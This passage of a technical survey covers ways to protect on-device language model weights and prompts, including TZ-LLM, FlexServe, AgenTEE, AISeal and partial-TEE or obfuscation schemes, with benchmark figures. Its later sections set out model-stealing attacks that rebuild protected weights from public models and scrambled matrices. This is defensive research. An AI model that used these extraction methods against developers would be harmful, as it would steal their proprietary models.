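When several tasks compete for the cores, TZ-LLM runs the model's calculations first. If none is ready, it works on the missing weights that the model will need soonest. It also divides memory allocation and decryption into short pieces, so it can interrupt them when a calculation becomes ready. Overlapping the steps reduced the time to first token (the wait before the answer begins) by up to 31.7%, and allowing interruptions reduced it by up to a further 16.2%.

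After answering a request, TZ-LLM keeps some of the decrypted weights in protected memory. If Linux needs memory, TZ-LLM wipes and releases the last layers first, so the next request can start immediately with the early layers while the later ones load again. Releasing memory from the end also keeps the protected region in one piece, as TrustZone requires. Keeping more layers shortens the wait, but once the remaining layers can load entirely during the computation, keeping even more brings little benefit.

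TZ-LLM avoids most of the 2.3-second startup time by storing an encrypted snapshot of the inference program after it has started up and restoring that snapshot for each request.

### Sharing the neural processor

TZ-LLM can't give the NPU to the secure side permanently, because ordinary apps need it too. Putting a complete NPU driver on each side would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base, because the TEE would have to include the Linux driver and the parts of Linux it relies on. For the researchers' NPU, that is over 60,000 lines of code. Switching between the two drivers would also take 32 milliseconds each time, because the receiving driver would have to set up the device again.

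The researchers noticed that most of this code has nothing to do with running a calculation. It manages power, sets the device's speed and decides whose turn it is. They left all of that in Linux and wrote a driver of about 1,000 lines for the TEE, which only starts protected calculations and detects when they finish. A protected calculation runs like this:

1. The inference program gives the calculation to the small driver. The driver places an empty job in Linux's queue to reserve a turn on the NPU.
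2. When Linux reaches the empty job, it hands the NPU to the small driver.
3. The small driver blocks Linux's access to the NPU's controls and redirects the NPU's signals to the secure side.
4. It waits until any job that Linux had already started has finished.
5. It allows the NPU to read the protected memory, checks that this calculation is the next one due, and starts it.
6. When the calculation ends, the driver withdraws the NPU's access to protected memory, returns the NPU to Linux and reports the empty job as complete.

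The order of steps 3 to 5 is essential. If the driver opened the protected memory before earlier jobs had finished, an attacker could use one of those jobs to copy the weights into normal memory. If the driver waited for earlier jobs to finish before blocking the controls, the attacker could start a new job just after the check.

Linux still schedules each protected calculation, so a compromised Linux could submit one twice or submit several in the wrong order. The small driver numbers the calculations and rejects any that arrive out of sequence. Linux can also block them entirely, in which case the user gets no answer but the weights stay secret.

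The small driver runs without the secure operating system's full privileges. It can access the NPU but no other secure device, and the NPU can read only the memory set aside for the model's calculations. A bug in the driver should therefore not expose other trusted programs' data, such as fingerprints or payment keys. The changes to the secure operating system itself total about 110 lines.

### How fast the protected model runs

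The researchers tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with an Arm processor, an NPU and 16 gigabytes of memory. They used eight-bit versions of TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B, which ranged from 1.0 to 7.9 gigabytes. The prompts came from collections of conversations, chat-summarizing tasks and phone-automation tasks. Other software occupied much of the memory during the tests, so Linux had to move many pages.

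| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed of writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The straightforward TrustZone version | 76.1 to 90.9% shorter | 0.9 to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected version that loads from storage | 5.2 to 28.3% longer | 1.3 to 4.9% slower |

Much of the improvement over the straightforward version comes from the NPU, which by itself shortened the wait by up to 87.2%. The straightforward version used only the processor cores, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

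The comparison with the unprotected version is more demanding because that version also uses the NPU and overlaps loading with computing. The remaining difference is therefore mostly the overhead of protection. Comparing TZ-LLM with an unprotected program that loads the whole model before computing would have made the overhead look smaller.

The cost of protection depends on the length of the prompt. These ranges cover the four models:

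| Prompt length | Extra wait compared with the unprotected version |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 2.5 to 22.3% |
| 128 tokens | 22.2 to 55.3% |
| 512 tokens | 10.2 to 15.2% |

With a short prompt, the program spends most of its time waiting for storage, and the cores can obtain memory and decrypt while it waits. With a long prompt, the NPU is busy long enough to hide most of this extra work. Medium prompts are the worst case because the cores have to do the extra work and their share of the model's calculations at about the same time. A phone assistant that receives many medium prompts would be slower than expected from the 28.3% figure.

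Some unprotected apps keep the whole model in memory between requests. TZ-LLM's wait was 8.1 to 21.2% longer than that on the summarizing and automation tasks. On the conversations, whose prompts were shorter, the paper puts the overhead at 2.5 to 3.7 times. (Its appendix gives the 5.2 to 28.3% range as the comparison with a preloaded model, but the main results show that it belongs to the version that loads from storage.)

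TZ-LLM writes the answer only slightly more slowly because it keeps the decrypted weights in memory until the answer is complete. It also has little effect on other apps. In the worst case, moving memory pages lowered their scores on Geekbench, a standard speed test, by 6.7%, and only while the model was processing a prompt.

These results may not carry over to phones. The board had a fast solid-state drive of the kind found in laptops, so a phone with slower storage would take longer to load the model. The researchers also didn't report battery use, which matters if a phone reads and decrypts gigabytes for every request.

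### Avoiding the search for unbroken memory

Wu and colleagues designed FlexServe to protect scattered pages, so Linux doesn't have to clear an unbroken stretch of memory. FlexServe's monitor, a small program that runs beneath Linux, controls a second set of page tables that determine which physical memory Linux can reach. To protect a page, the monitor removes it from these tables. The secure side can still use the page, and Linux can get it back when apps need memory. Obtaining 8 gigabytes this way took 0.57 seconds, about as long as an ordinary allocation, instead of 6.44 seconds.

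TZ-LLM had considered this method and rejected it. The second set of tables slows down every app while it is active, by 2.0% on average and up to 9.8% in the paper's tests. It also doesn't stop devices that read memory directly, so the monitor has to control their access separately.

FlexServe deals with both objections. The monitor also removes protected pages from the devices' own page tables, and it switches off the second set of tables when the model has been idle for a while. Switching them back on takes about 3 milliseconds. But as *TZ-LLM* points out, decrypted weights can't stay in such memory once the protection is off, so the next request has to load them again. The monitor also adds about 4,500 lines of code to the trusted computing base.

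With no weights cached, FlexServe produced its first token 1.85 times as fast, on average, as a TrustZone version that used the NPU and overlapped its steps but still needed contiguous memory. That version resembles TZ-LLM but lacks some of its refinements, so we can't tell from this result exactly how FlexServe compares with TZ-LLM. Both systems come from the same institute, and we still don't know how fast either runs on an actual phone.

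Once memory is quick to obtain, decryption takes up a larger share of the wait. It isn't the slowest step, but it competes with the model for processor cores and memory access. In Wu and colleagues' test with Llama 3.1 8B and a 128-token prompt, decrypting during the computation lengthened it from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds. Some phones have hardware that would avoid this by decrypting data on its way from storage to memory. The researchers estimated that such hardware would shorten the wait by another 16%, but they had to emulate its effect because their board didn't have it.

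### What an attacker can still do

TZ-LLM's threat model excludes physical attacks. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone with the equipment to read the memory chips directly can get the decrypted weights.

It also excludes side channels. Linux can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU calculation takes. This may reveal the model's structure, such as the sizes of its layers, but not the values of the weights. The researchers knew of no public case of someone using a side channel to steal a language model's weights from a device. They suggest loading dummy weights and running dummy calculations to hide the pattern, which would take extra time.

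Flaws in the trusted software may be a more practical concern. The design assumes that the secure operating system, the small NPU driver and the inference program all work correctly. The secure operating system had about 17,000 lines before the changes, far fewer than Linux. But the inference program is based on llama.cpp, a large open-source package that handles the model file and every prompt. If a specially written prompt could exploit a bug in it, the attacker would gain access to the one program that holds the decrypted weights. The Keymaster flaw in Samsung's phones shows that serious mistakes occur in TrustZone software, and millions of devices can share them.

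The app that sends the request remains outside TrustZone. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker who controls Linux can read and alter what the app sends and receives, even though the weights and the KV cache stay protected. If the app supplies the system prompt with each request, the attacker can read the prompt. A developer could instead encrypt the prompt with the model and have the inference program add it to each request inside TrustZone, but neither paper tests this.

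### Models that load weights as they need them

TZ-LLM works best when a model uses all its weights in a predictable order, but mixture-of-experts models divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only some of them for each token. TZ-LLM can't predict which experts a request will need, so it loads them all, and the user waits for weights that the model may not use. The extra loading helps only if later requests use those experts while they are still in memory. Wu and colleagues say that FlexServe's design suits such models, but their prototype supports only the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and they did not test a mixture-of-experts model.

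Some models are too big to load fully into memory. In 2026 Apple introduced AFM 3 Core Advanced, a model with 20 billion weights for its most capable devices. The whole model stays in flash storage, and only 1 to 4 billion weights are active at a time. Flash is too slow to supply different experts for every token, so the model selects a set for each prompt and updates it periodically while writing the answer. Many of the active weights are the same for every prompt, so the model only has to swap the rest.

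Apple's description doesn't mention encrypting these weights, so the following is an inference about how a model of this kind would behave under a scheme like TZ-LLM's. The device would have to decrypt weights for each request, possibly several times during one answer, because every newly chosen expert would arrive encrypted. If the model exchanged a billion weights stored at four bits each, that would be half a gigabyte, which takes about 0.25 seconds to read and 0.06 seconds to decrypt at the speeds measured for TZ-LLM. Reading would still take longer, but decryption would now interrupt or slow the writing of the answer, which it never does in TZ-LLM.

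TZ-LLM adds and releases protected memory only at the end of the region, but a new expert might have to replace one in the middle. Linux can't write there, so it would have to put the encrypted expert in normal memory first, and the inference program would then have to copy it into protected memory. FlexServe could instead protect or release individual pages. In either system, Linux would still fetch the experts from storage, so an attacker could see which ones each prompt activated unless the program disguised its requests.

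## Isolated virtual machines for prompts and weights on phones

TZ-LLM keeps the weights inside TrustZone, but the app that sends the request stays outside, so an attacker who controls Android can read any system prompt the app supplies. In April 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Dartmouth College presented AgenTEE, a prototype that puts the assistant's program and prompt in protected memory along with the weights. It relies on a newer Arm technology that no phone seems to have yet. On 7 October 2026, Google announced AISeal, which also isolates AI software from Android. Google built it mainly to protect the user's data, whereas AgenTEE protects the developers' prompts, code and weights.

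### How Arm's confidential virtual machines work

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs it on the real computer and can normally read all its memory. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension to the Armv9 processor design, prevents the hypervisor from reading the memory of protected virtual machines, which Arm calls realms.

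CCA keeps TrustZone's normal and secure states and adds one for realms and one for the phone's most privileged firmware. Mordaunt (2026) explains in *Confidential Computing on Arm* that this firmware keeps a table assigning every page of memory to one of the four states. The hardware checks the table at each access and blocks software that has no right to the page. A hypervisor can add a realm's page to its own page tables, but it still can't read the page, because only the firmware can change the table that the hardware checks. The hardware applies the same check to devices that read memory directly.

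The firmware can change the table while the phone is running, so it turns ordinary pages into realm memory when a realm starts, then wipes and returns them when the realm ends. Realms therefore don't need the large contiguous blocks of memory that slowed TZ-LLM down. Realms can also run existing Linux software.

The hypervisor still controls when a realm runs and how much memory it gets, but it has to send its requests through the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a trusted program that sets up realms. Abdollahi and colleagues report that the RMM has about 27,000 lines of code and the hypervisor about 300,000. CCA removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. A compromised hypervisor can stop a realm from running but can't read its contents.

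### Starting an assistant built by several companies

Suppose a travel company has written an assistant that plans trips. The model comes from an AI company, and a bank supplies a payment app that the assistant can call. Each company wants to hide its part from the phone's main operating system and from the other two. AgenTEE gives each of them a separate realm and starts the assistant like this:

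1. The main operating system loads a publicly available image, containing an operating system and supporting software but no secrets, into each realm. The RMM computes a hash of the image.
2. Each realm opens an encrypted connection (TLS, as on secure web pages) to the company whose part it will run.
3. The realm sends that company an attestation signed by the RMM, which includes the hash.
4. The company compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, it sends its secrets over the connection: the travel company its prompt and program code, the AI company its weights, and the bank its credentials.
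5. The realms attest themselves to one another and set up shared memory that the hypervisor can't read.
6. The assistant's realm reports that it is ready. An ordinary app on the phone's screen passes the user's requests to it and displays the answers.

The attestation in step 3 must be tied to the connection from step 2. Otherwise an attacker could start a genuine realm, take its attestation and present it over a connection to a fake realm. The usual fix is to include the connection's public key in the data the hardware signs.

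The hash covers only the public image, because the secrets arrive later. This is enough for the travel company to check its own realm, since it knows which secrets it will send. Other companies learn less from the hash. If the bank's realm checks the assistant's realm, the bank can confirm that the assistant's realm started from the expected image, but not what the travel company's private code will do with a customer's account details, so the bank still has to limit what the assistant can request.

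The travel company also has to expose its prompt to the AI company's realm, because the model needs it as input. The prompt crosses the shared memory in readable form, and the model's realm then holds the KV cache computed from it. The prompt stays secret only if the software in that realm neither stores it nor sends it out. The travel company can check this by inspecting the inference software, if that software is part of the public image.

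AgenTEE doesn't hide the user's questions or the assistant's answers from Android. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own phones, including the main operating system. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels.

### What the evaluation measured

The researchers built two assistants: a chatbot that answers free-form questions, and a trip planner whose longer prompts include a destination, a budget and the traveller's interests. They ran each with two small models, GPT2-Medium (437 megabytes) and Llama-3.2-1B (773 megabytes), and compared AgenTEE with two less protected versions. One ran the assistant and the model as ordinary programs under the same operating system, and the other put them in two ordinary virtual machines. These are the median times for nine queries, from sending a prompt to receiving the answer:

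| Assistant and model | Ordinary programs | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | AgenTEE's overhead over ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT2-Medium | 93.5 s | 96.3 s | 98.3 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B | 277.8 s | 284.9 s | 289.6 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT2-Medium | 163.8 s | 169.0 s | 170.8 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama-3.2-1B | 462.3 s | 473.3 s | 485.2 s | 4.9% |

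The paper lists an overhead of 4.08% in the last row, but the times it reports give 4.9%. Its main claim, that the overhead is below 5.15%, holds with either figure. Between half and three quarters of the extra time comes from using virtual machines at all, and CCA's software adds the rest.

In one test, the chatbot with GPT2-Medium, AgenTEE's overhead is larger when only the model's calculations are counted, at 6.57%. The version with ordinary programs spent 1.3 seconds of that test outside the model, while AgenTEE spent 0.03 seconds, which makes AgenTEE look better over the whole query. The paper doesn't explain the 1.3 seconds. Each test had only nine queries, so differences of about a percentage point may not mean much.

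Eight minutes is too long to wait for a travel plan. The answers were this slow because the researchers ran the models on the processor cores of a Radxa Rock 5B, a cheap development board. The other systems in the comparison ran under the same conditions, so the percentages are still informative. On a phone with a neural processor, however, the model would finish much sooner, and any fixed delay from the isolation would make up a larger share of the total time.

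Realms will need a safe way to use such a neural processor. Mordaunt describes a CCA extension that lets a realm check a device's attestation and then give the device access to the realm's memory. The device belongs to only one realm at a time, so a phone would have to assign the neural processor to either the assistant or the camera, much as TZ-LLM did.

### Whether the hardware exists yet

The board's processor is older than CCA and lacks the hardware that checks each memory access. Abdollahi and colleagues used OpenCCA, an open-source project that runs CCA's software on such boards. The prototype therefore reproduces the work of creating and switching between realms but doesn't protect them, and its timings omit any delay from the missing hardware. The researchers acknowledge that it can't exactly predict performance on real CCA chips, none of which were commercially available when they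 wrote.

This has begun to change in data centres. Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 server chip implements CCA, and Microsoft (2026) announced an early-access preview of virtual machines that run on it. If Microsoft lets customers create realms, researchers could measure CCA's speed on real hardware, but they couldn't use a server chip to measure its effect on a phone's battery and memory.

Phones seem no closer to supporting CCA. In June 2026, Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues still had to test the CCA design in *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* on an emulator and an older Arm board. Many phones already have Armv9 processors, but chip makers can leave CCA out. Developers were also still adding CCA support to Linux's built-in hypervisor in July 2026, according to Mordaunt.

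### Sending the weights or only the key

The evaluation timed queries to an assistant that was already running, so it excluded the launch, when each company sends its secrets. For a large model, the launch could take far longer than the delays in the table.

A phone with a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about 11 minutes to download an 8-gigabyte model, and about a minute to download the 773-megabyte Llama model. A realm's memory is wiped when the realm ends, so the phone would have to download the weights again at the next launch. If a million customers each started an assistant that uses the 8-gigabyte model once a day, the AI company would send 8 petabytes a day. Leaving the realm running avoids the repeat downloads but permanently occupies 8 gigabytes of memory.

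A practical system would store the encrypted weights on the phone and fetch only the 32-byte data key. The realm would attest itself to the AI company's server, receive the key in a fraction of a second and decrypt the stored weights in its own memory. At the speeds measured for TZ-LLM, reading and decrypting the weights would take about 5 seconds.

In the paper's launch procedure, each company sends the model, the prompt or the code itself. The researchers don't describe storing an encrypted copy or releasing a key separately. Adding this would be a small change, because the AI company could send a key in step 4 instead of the weights if the public image contained code to read and decrypt the encrypted file.

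The travel company has less reason to change anything. Its 12-kilobyte prompt takes about a millisecond to send, apart from the usual network delay. Sending it at every launch keeps even an encrypted copy off the phone's storage and gives every customer the latest version without an app update.

### Using the assistant offline

This design needs a connection at every launch, whereas Apple's Core ML is supposed to fetch a model's key only once. If the travel assistant was running before its user's plane took off, it can keep running, because the realm has the key and the weights in memory. But Android may close it to free memory for another app, and then it won't start again until the plane lands.

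To work offline, the realm has to save the key on the phone in a form that only the same software can open. Kuhne and colleagues describe such a feature, called sealing, in Android's existing protected virtual machines. As the phone starts each layer of software, it measures that layer and derives a key from the measurements. A program can use this key to encrypt its stored data. If someone alters the program, the measurements change, so the phone derives a different key and the altered program can't read the data.

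| Source of the weights at launch | Wait for an 8 GB model | Starts offline | When the developer can refuse a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the developer | About 11 minutes | No | At every launch |
| Encrypted copy on the phone, key from the developer | About 5 seconds | No | At every launch |
| Encrypted copy on the phone, sealed key | About 5 seconds | Yes | Only when the app next connects |

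The phone's owner could exploit the arrangement in the last row. Suppose researchers find a security hole in the public image and the AI company stops releasing keys to that version. An owner who has already sealed a key can keep the phone offline, start the old version and exploit the hole. The old software's measurements still match, so the phone derives the correct sealing key. To prevent this, the phone must refuse to run outdated software, but Kuhne and colleagues describe Android's rollback protection for these virtual machines as experimental.

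The AI company could also let the sealed key expire, say after 30 days, so that the app has to connect once a month. The realm would then need a clock that the owner can't turn back, which rules out the one Android controls. For many assistants, a month offline is more than enough. Others don't need offline use at all. Abdollahi and colleagues give speed and privacy, not offline use, as the reasons for running assistants on phones.

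### Google's AISeal

AISeal stores the personal information that an assistant needs, such as messages and calendar entries, in a virtual machine that Android can't read. Google designed AISeal to keep this data isolated even if an attacker fully compromises the main operating system, according to *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026). Google had made its plans public by May, when Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) listed AISeal among the features of Android 17.

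The virtual machine, which Google calls a vault, can contain an encrypted database, a language model and assistant programs. If the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments, the assistant looks them up and the model writes the summary, all inside the vault. Google intends the vault's outbound controls to let only the finished answer reach Android. Part of this is still planned. Ang and Jiang say that running foundation models (large general-purpose models) in the vault depends on "future integrations" with AICore, Android's service for on-device AI.

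Google is rolling out the protected database first but hasn't named the phones that have it, according to *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, an Arabic news report from elbalad.news. MediaTek supports AISeal in its Dimensity 9600 Pro chip, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips will follow. Google is also working on giving the vault direct access to the phone's AI accelerator but hasn't announced a date. A phone with a supported chip may therefore still run its assistant outside the vault.

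The two designs protect different people's secrets:

| Secret | AgenTEE | AISeal as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt and code | Hidden from Android and from the other companies | Not the stated purpose, though assistants may later run in the vault |
| Model weights | Hidden from Android and from the other companies | Not the stated purpose, and models don't run in the vault yet |
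| User's stored messages and calendar | Hidden only if an app keeps them in its own realm | Hidden from Android |
| Final answer | Android can read it | Android can read it |

The two designs differ because they assume different attackers. AISeal protects a phone's owner from an intruder, while AgenTEE must also keep developers' secrets from an owner who has taken control of Android. The same isolation could in principle serve both purposes, since an owner with full control of Android still can't read the vault's memory. But Google manages AISeal centrally, and it is unclear whether an independent developer could put a model into the vault and receive an attestation before sending the model's key.

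AISeal also separates AI services less strictly. Several services share one virtual machine, with internal access controls between them, which saves memory and battery because the phone runs one extra operating system instead of several. AgenTEE's separate realms use more memory, but a bug in the bank's app doesn't by itself expose the travel company's prompt. Sharing a virtual machine makes sense when one company vouches for all the services in it. Companies that distrust one another would have more reason to use separate realms.

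### Relying on the hypervisor

AISeal depends on pKVM (protected KVM), a hypervisor that runs beneath Android. Like FlexServe's monitor, pKVM hides protected memory from the main operating system by removing pages from a second set of page tables.

Abdollahi and colleagues object that this isolation depends on the hypervisor, which remains part of the trusted computing base, and that no hardware mechanism enforces it. The processor does enforce the page tables at every access, so Google can fairly describe the vault as hardware-isolated. But pKVM sets the contents of those tables, and nothing checks them. If a bug left one of the vault's pages in Android's tables, Android could read that page. Under CCA, the firmware's separate table would still block the access.

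Kuhne and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, reach a similar conclusion, calling the hypervisor a single point of failure with more power than it needs. A malicious virtual machine that broke into the hypervisor could read the memory of Android and every other virtual machine. They also criticize the protection against someone who reads the memory chips directly. Newer Arm processors can encrypt memory, but phone makers may leave this off for Android to save power and avoid delays. Even with encryption on, Android and its protected virtual machines share one encryption key, whereas CCA can give each realm its own.

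Google responds that outside experts have tested pKVM unusually thoroughly. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* reports that pKVM achieved Level 5 of SESIP, a certification scheme for the security of connected devices. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* explains that a company assesses its own product for the first of SESIP's five levels, while the top two require a rigorous evaluation. Dekra, a certification laboratory, tested pKVM by trying to break it with attacks meant to represent those of skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge.

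Google adds that many trusted execution environments have no formal certification or only a lower one. Since pKVM is open source, phone makers can all build on the same tested code, and Google says it will require them to use isolation of this standard for various security functions. These are reasonable grounds for not assuming that secure hardware is automatically better. Samsung's Keymaster, for example, leaked keys even though it ran inside TrustZone, and CCA's firmware could have bugs too.

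The certificate makes a serious bug in pKVM less likely but doesn't reduce the damage one could do. It also doesn't cover the database, the model or the assistants that run in the vault. Abdollahi and colleagues give a figure of 300,000 lines for a hypervisor but no separate figure for pKVM, so this doesn't settle the matter. CCA's design is stronger in theory because a faulty hypervisor can't access a realm's contents, but pKVM is the more realistic choice for a phone on sale today.

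Aster, a system built by Kuhne and colleagues, combines the two. It keeps Android's existing way of managing protected virtual machines but runs each one in a realm. It ran an existing Android test app and new programs that generated keys and one-time passwords, with little loss of speed. AISeal uses the same Android framework, so a future phone with CCA might be able to run AISeal's vault in a realm without Google having to redesign it.

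## Protecting part of a model, or doing without secure hardware

Running a whole model in isolation, as TZ-LLM and AgenTEE do, requires hardware that phones lack or cooperation from the phone's maker. Researchers have therefore looked for methods with fewer of these requirements. Some methods put only part of the model in a TEE or withhold a small piece of the weights. Others use no secure hardware and either hide the key in program code or compute on weights that stay encrypted.

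### Splitting a model between the TEE and the graphics processor

A model can run up to 50 times slower when all of it runs in a TEE without the graphics processor. Since 2018, several research groups have proposed keeping a few sensitive layers in the TEE and running the others on the graphics processor, where the phone's owner can read them. The groups assumed the exposed layers would be of little use on their own.

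Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this assumption against an attacker who also has public models. Developers often start from a public pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data, so the finished model still resembles the public one. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker finds a public model with the same structure as the protected one.
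2. They replace its weights with the exposed weights wherever they can. The hidden parts keep their public values.
3. They ask the protected model for answers and train the copy on them, using fewer queries than 1% of the original training set.

The researchers chose one published scheme for each of five ways of splitting a model, and attacked 12 combinations of image-recognition models and datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copy for one combination (ResNet18 on the CIFAR100 images), and the average over all 12 relative to an attack on a model that runs entirely in a TEE:

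| Scheme | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The steps between the large multiplications, whose weights it scrambles | 78.5% | 4.28 |
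| Full protection | The whole model | 15.4% | 1.00 |

SOTER did best on average but still lost about 84% of the benefit of full protection. ShadowNet lost all of it, and the researchers could recover 95% of its scrambled weights.

Moving more layers into the TEE improves protection but soon removes most of the saving from protecting only part of the model. To match full protection, the four schemes with an adjustable split had to run 82 to 95% of the computation in the TEE on average. The amount also varied unpredictably, so a developer would have to carry out the attack to find out how much to protect. For the model AlexNet, protecting the last layers, which accounted for 39% of the computation, was enough on one dataset, but another dataset required 100%.

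### Training the private part separately

Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing which layers to expose after fine-tuning leaks private information, because fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the model and any exposed layer contains some of what the model learned. Their system, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged and adds small private slices between its layers. Only the slices learn from the private data, so only they need to be secret. TEESlice then removes the least important slices for as long as the model stays accurate enough.

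The graphics processor runs the public layers, but the numbers passing through them would reveal what the slices do, so the TEE first adds a random mask to each number. Suppose a public weight is 3 and the secret input is 5. The TEE adds a mask of 20 and sends 25. The graphics processor returns 75, and the TEE subtracts 3 × 20, which it computed in advance, to get 15. The real system does this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that the masked number reveals nothing about the input. The TEE can also check the graphics processor's results with a quick random test.

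Copies stolen from models protected by TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen from a fully protected model, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in a larger test. The TEE did about 5% of the computation. On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 2 to 8 when the whole model ran in the TEE and 103 to 495 with no protection. TEESlice spent only 3% of its running time on the graphics processor and the rest on the slices, the steps between multiplications, and moving data in and out of the TEE.

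The masks are safe only if the TEE never reuses them, and computing the effect of a fresh mask takes as much work as the multiplication it protects. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe the usual shortcut of storing a few masks with their effects and mixing them in new proportions each time. With ten stored masks, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions. An attacker who collects enough masked data can identify that subspace and remove it. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of a protected Llama-3 8B in about six minutes. They attacked other systems, not TEESlice, in which the masks' effects are computed ahead of time. But a phone using TEESlice to write thousands of tokens a day would need a large supply of unused masks.

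TEESlice also requires the developer to build on a public model, so a company that trained its own model from scratch has no public part to expose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method would suit language models, with a small adapter as the private part, but the largest test of this kind in their paper used BART, an older and much smaller text model.

### Encrypting selected layers with a TPM

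*On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, a poster by Bang and Lee at the MobiSec conference in December 2025, uses the research on splitting only to decide which layers to encrypt. The whole model still runs on the ordinary processor. The key is in the device's TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip or an equivalent protected program that can use a key without revealing it. The TPM can also block use of the key if the device has started modified software.

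On a Raspberry Pi, encrypting two layers of ResNet18 lengthened the first run from 100 to 127 milliseconds. Later runs still took 100 milliseconds. If someone copies the files to another device, the encrypted layers won't load.

The poster's threat model includes an attacker with full control of the operating system, but excludes physical attacks and attacks on the TPM. Bang and Lee acknowledge that an attacker who controls the operating system can read the decrypted layers in memory. Their protection therefore works mainly against people who have the files but not the device.

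Even those people may not need the key, because the copied files include the unencrypted layers, and Zhang and colleagues showed how to fill in missing layers from a public model. A thief without the device can't query the protected model for training data, but may already have suitable data. The poster reports only that the encrypted layers fail to load elsewhere, and doesn't say what happens if someone replaces and retrains them. Since decrypting one of the layers took 3.3 milliseconds, encrypting the whole model might have been practical.

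### Scrambling the exposed weights

For language models, many researchers have followed ShadowNet's approach. The TEE scrambles each weight matrix (a table of weights), sends it to the graphics processor for the multiplication, and unscrambles the result. This saves time only if unscrambling is much faster than the multiplication, so designers have favoured simple operations such as reordering the columns or multiplying each by a secret number.

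These operations don't change a column's direction, which can help an attacker match it to the public model. Suppose a column of the public model is (3, 4), and fine-tuning changed it to (3.1, 3.9). The TEE multiplies it by 10 and moves it elsewhere in the matrix. The attacker sees (31, 39), which points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), and no other column is likely to match as well. *Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this to undo five schemes. The paper then proposed ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column, so that the directions change.

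Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026). Every column contains some of the same secret column, so an attacker can identify that column's direction by analysing the whole matrix at once. The attacker then removes it and matches what is left with the public model. In six tests, this found the correct position of at least 99.92% of the columns without querying the protected model. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5% of inputs.

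ArrowCloak's designers gave a mathematical argument for its security based on Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. They needed to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote their own equation to look like Learning with Errors, which doesn't prove that the equation is hard to solve.

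Mixing in more secret columns does weaken the attack. With 512 of them, the reconstructed model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. The model was BERT-base, whose square matrices have 768 columns. To correct the result for one of these matrices, however, the TEE would do 2 × 512 × 768 multiplications per token, a third more than the 768 × 768 needed to multiply by the whole matrix itself.

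In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published schemes each use one or more of four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a few shared secret columns. ArrowCloak combines three of these, and the other six use one each. They attacked five of the schemes, and a combination of all four operations, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The stolen copies averaged 90 to 91% accuracy, compared with 91% for an attacker who has the unprotected weights and 63% for one who has only the public model. The attack compares several scrambled versions of the same matrix, so regularly changing the scrambling, as some schemes do to frustrate attackers, gives the attacker more data.

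Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the columns with one another and doing the same with the rows. This brought the stolen copies down to 62%. They tested the defence only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to it, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. Given what happened to ArrowCloak within about a year, developers should wait for other people to try to break it. The prototype was also slow. It took 0.9 seconds to run one of BERT-base's 12 blocks, and the graphics processor accounted for 5 milliseconds of that.

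### LoREnc and the missing piece of the weights

Ordinary encryption makes every byte of a file unreadable. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, instead take a small but essential piece out of each weight matrix and leave the rest readable. Take this matrix W, which splits into two simpler ones:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W, row 1 | 5 | 4 |
| W, row 2 | 4 | 5 |
| L, row 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
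| L, row 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| W − L, row 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| W − L, row 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard method, finds L, the strongest component of W. Multiplying W by the input (1, 1) gives (9, 9), but multiplying W − L by the same input gives (0, 0), so the strongest response is gone. For the input (1, −1), W and W − L both give (1, −1).

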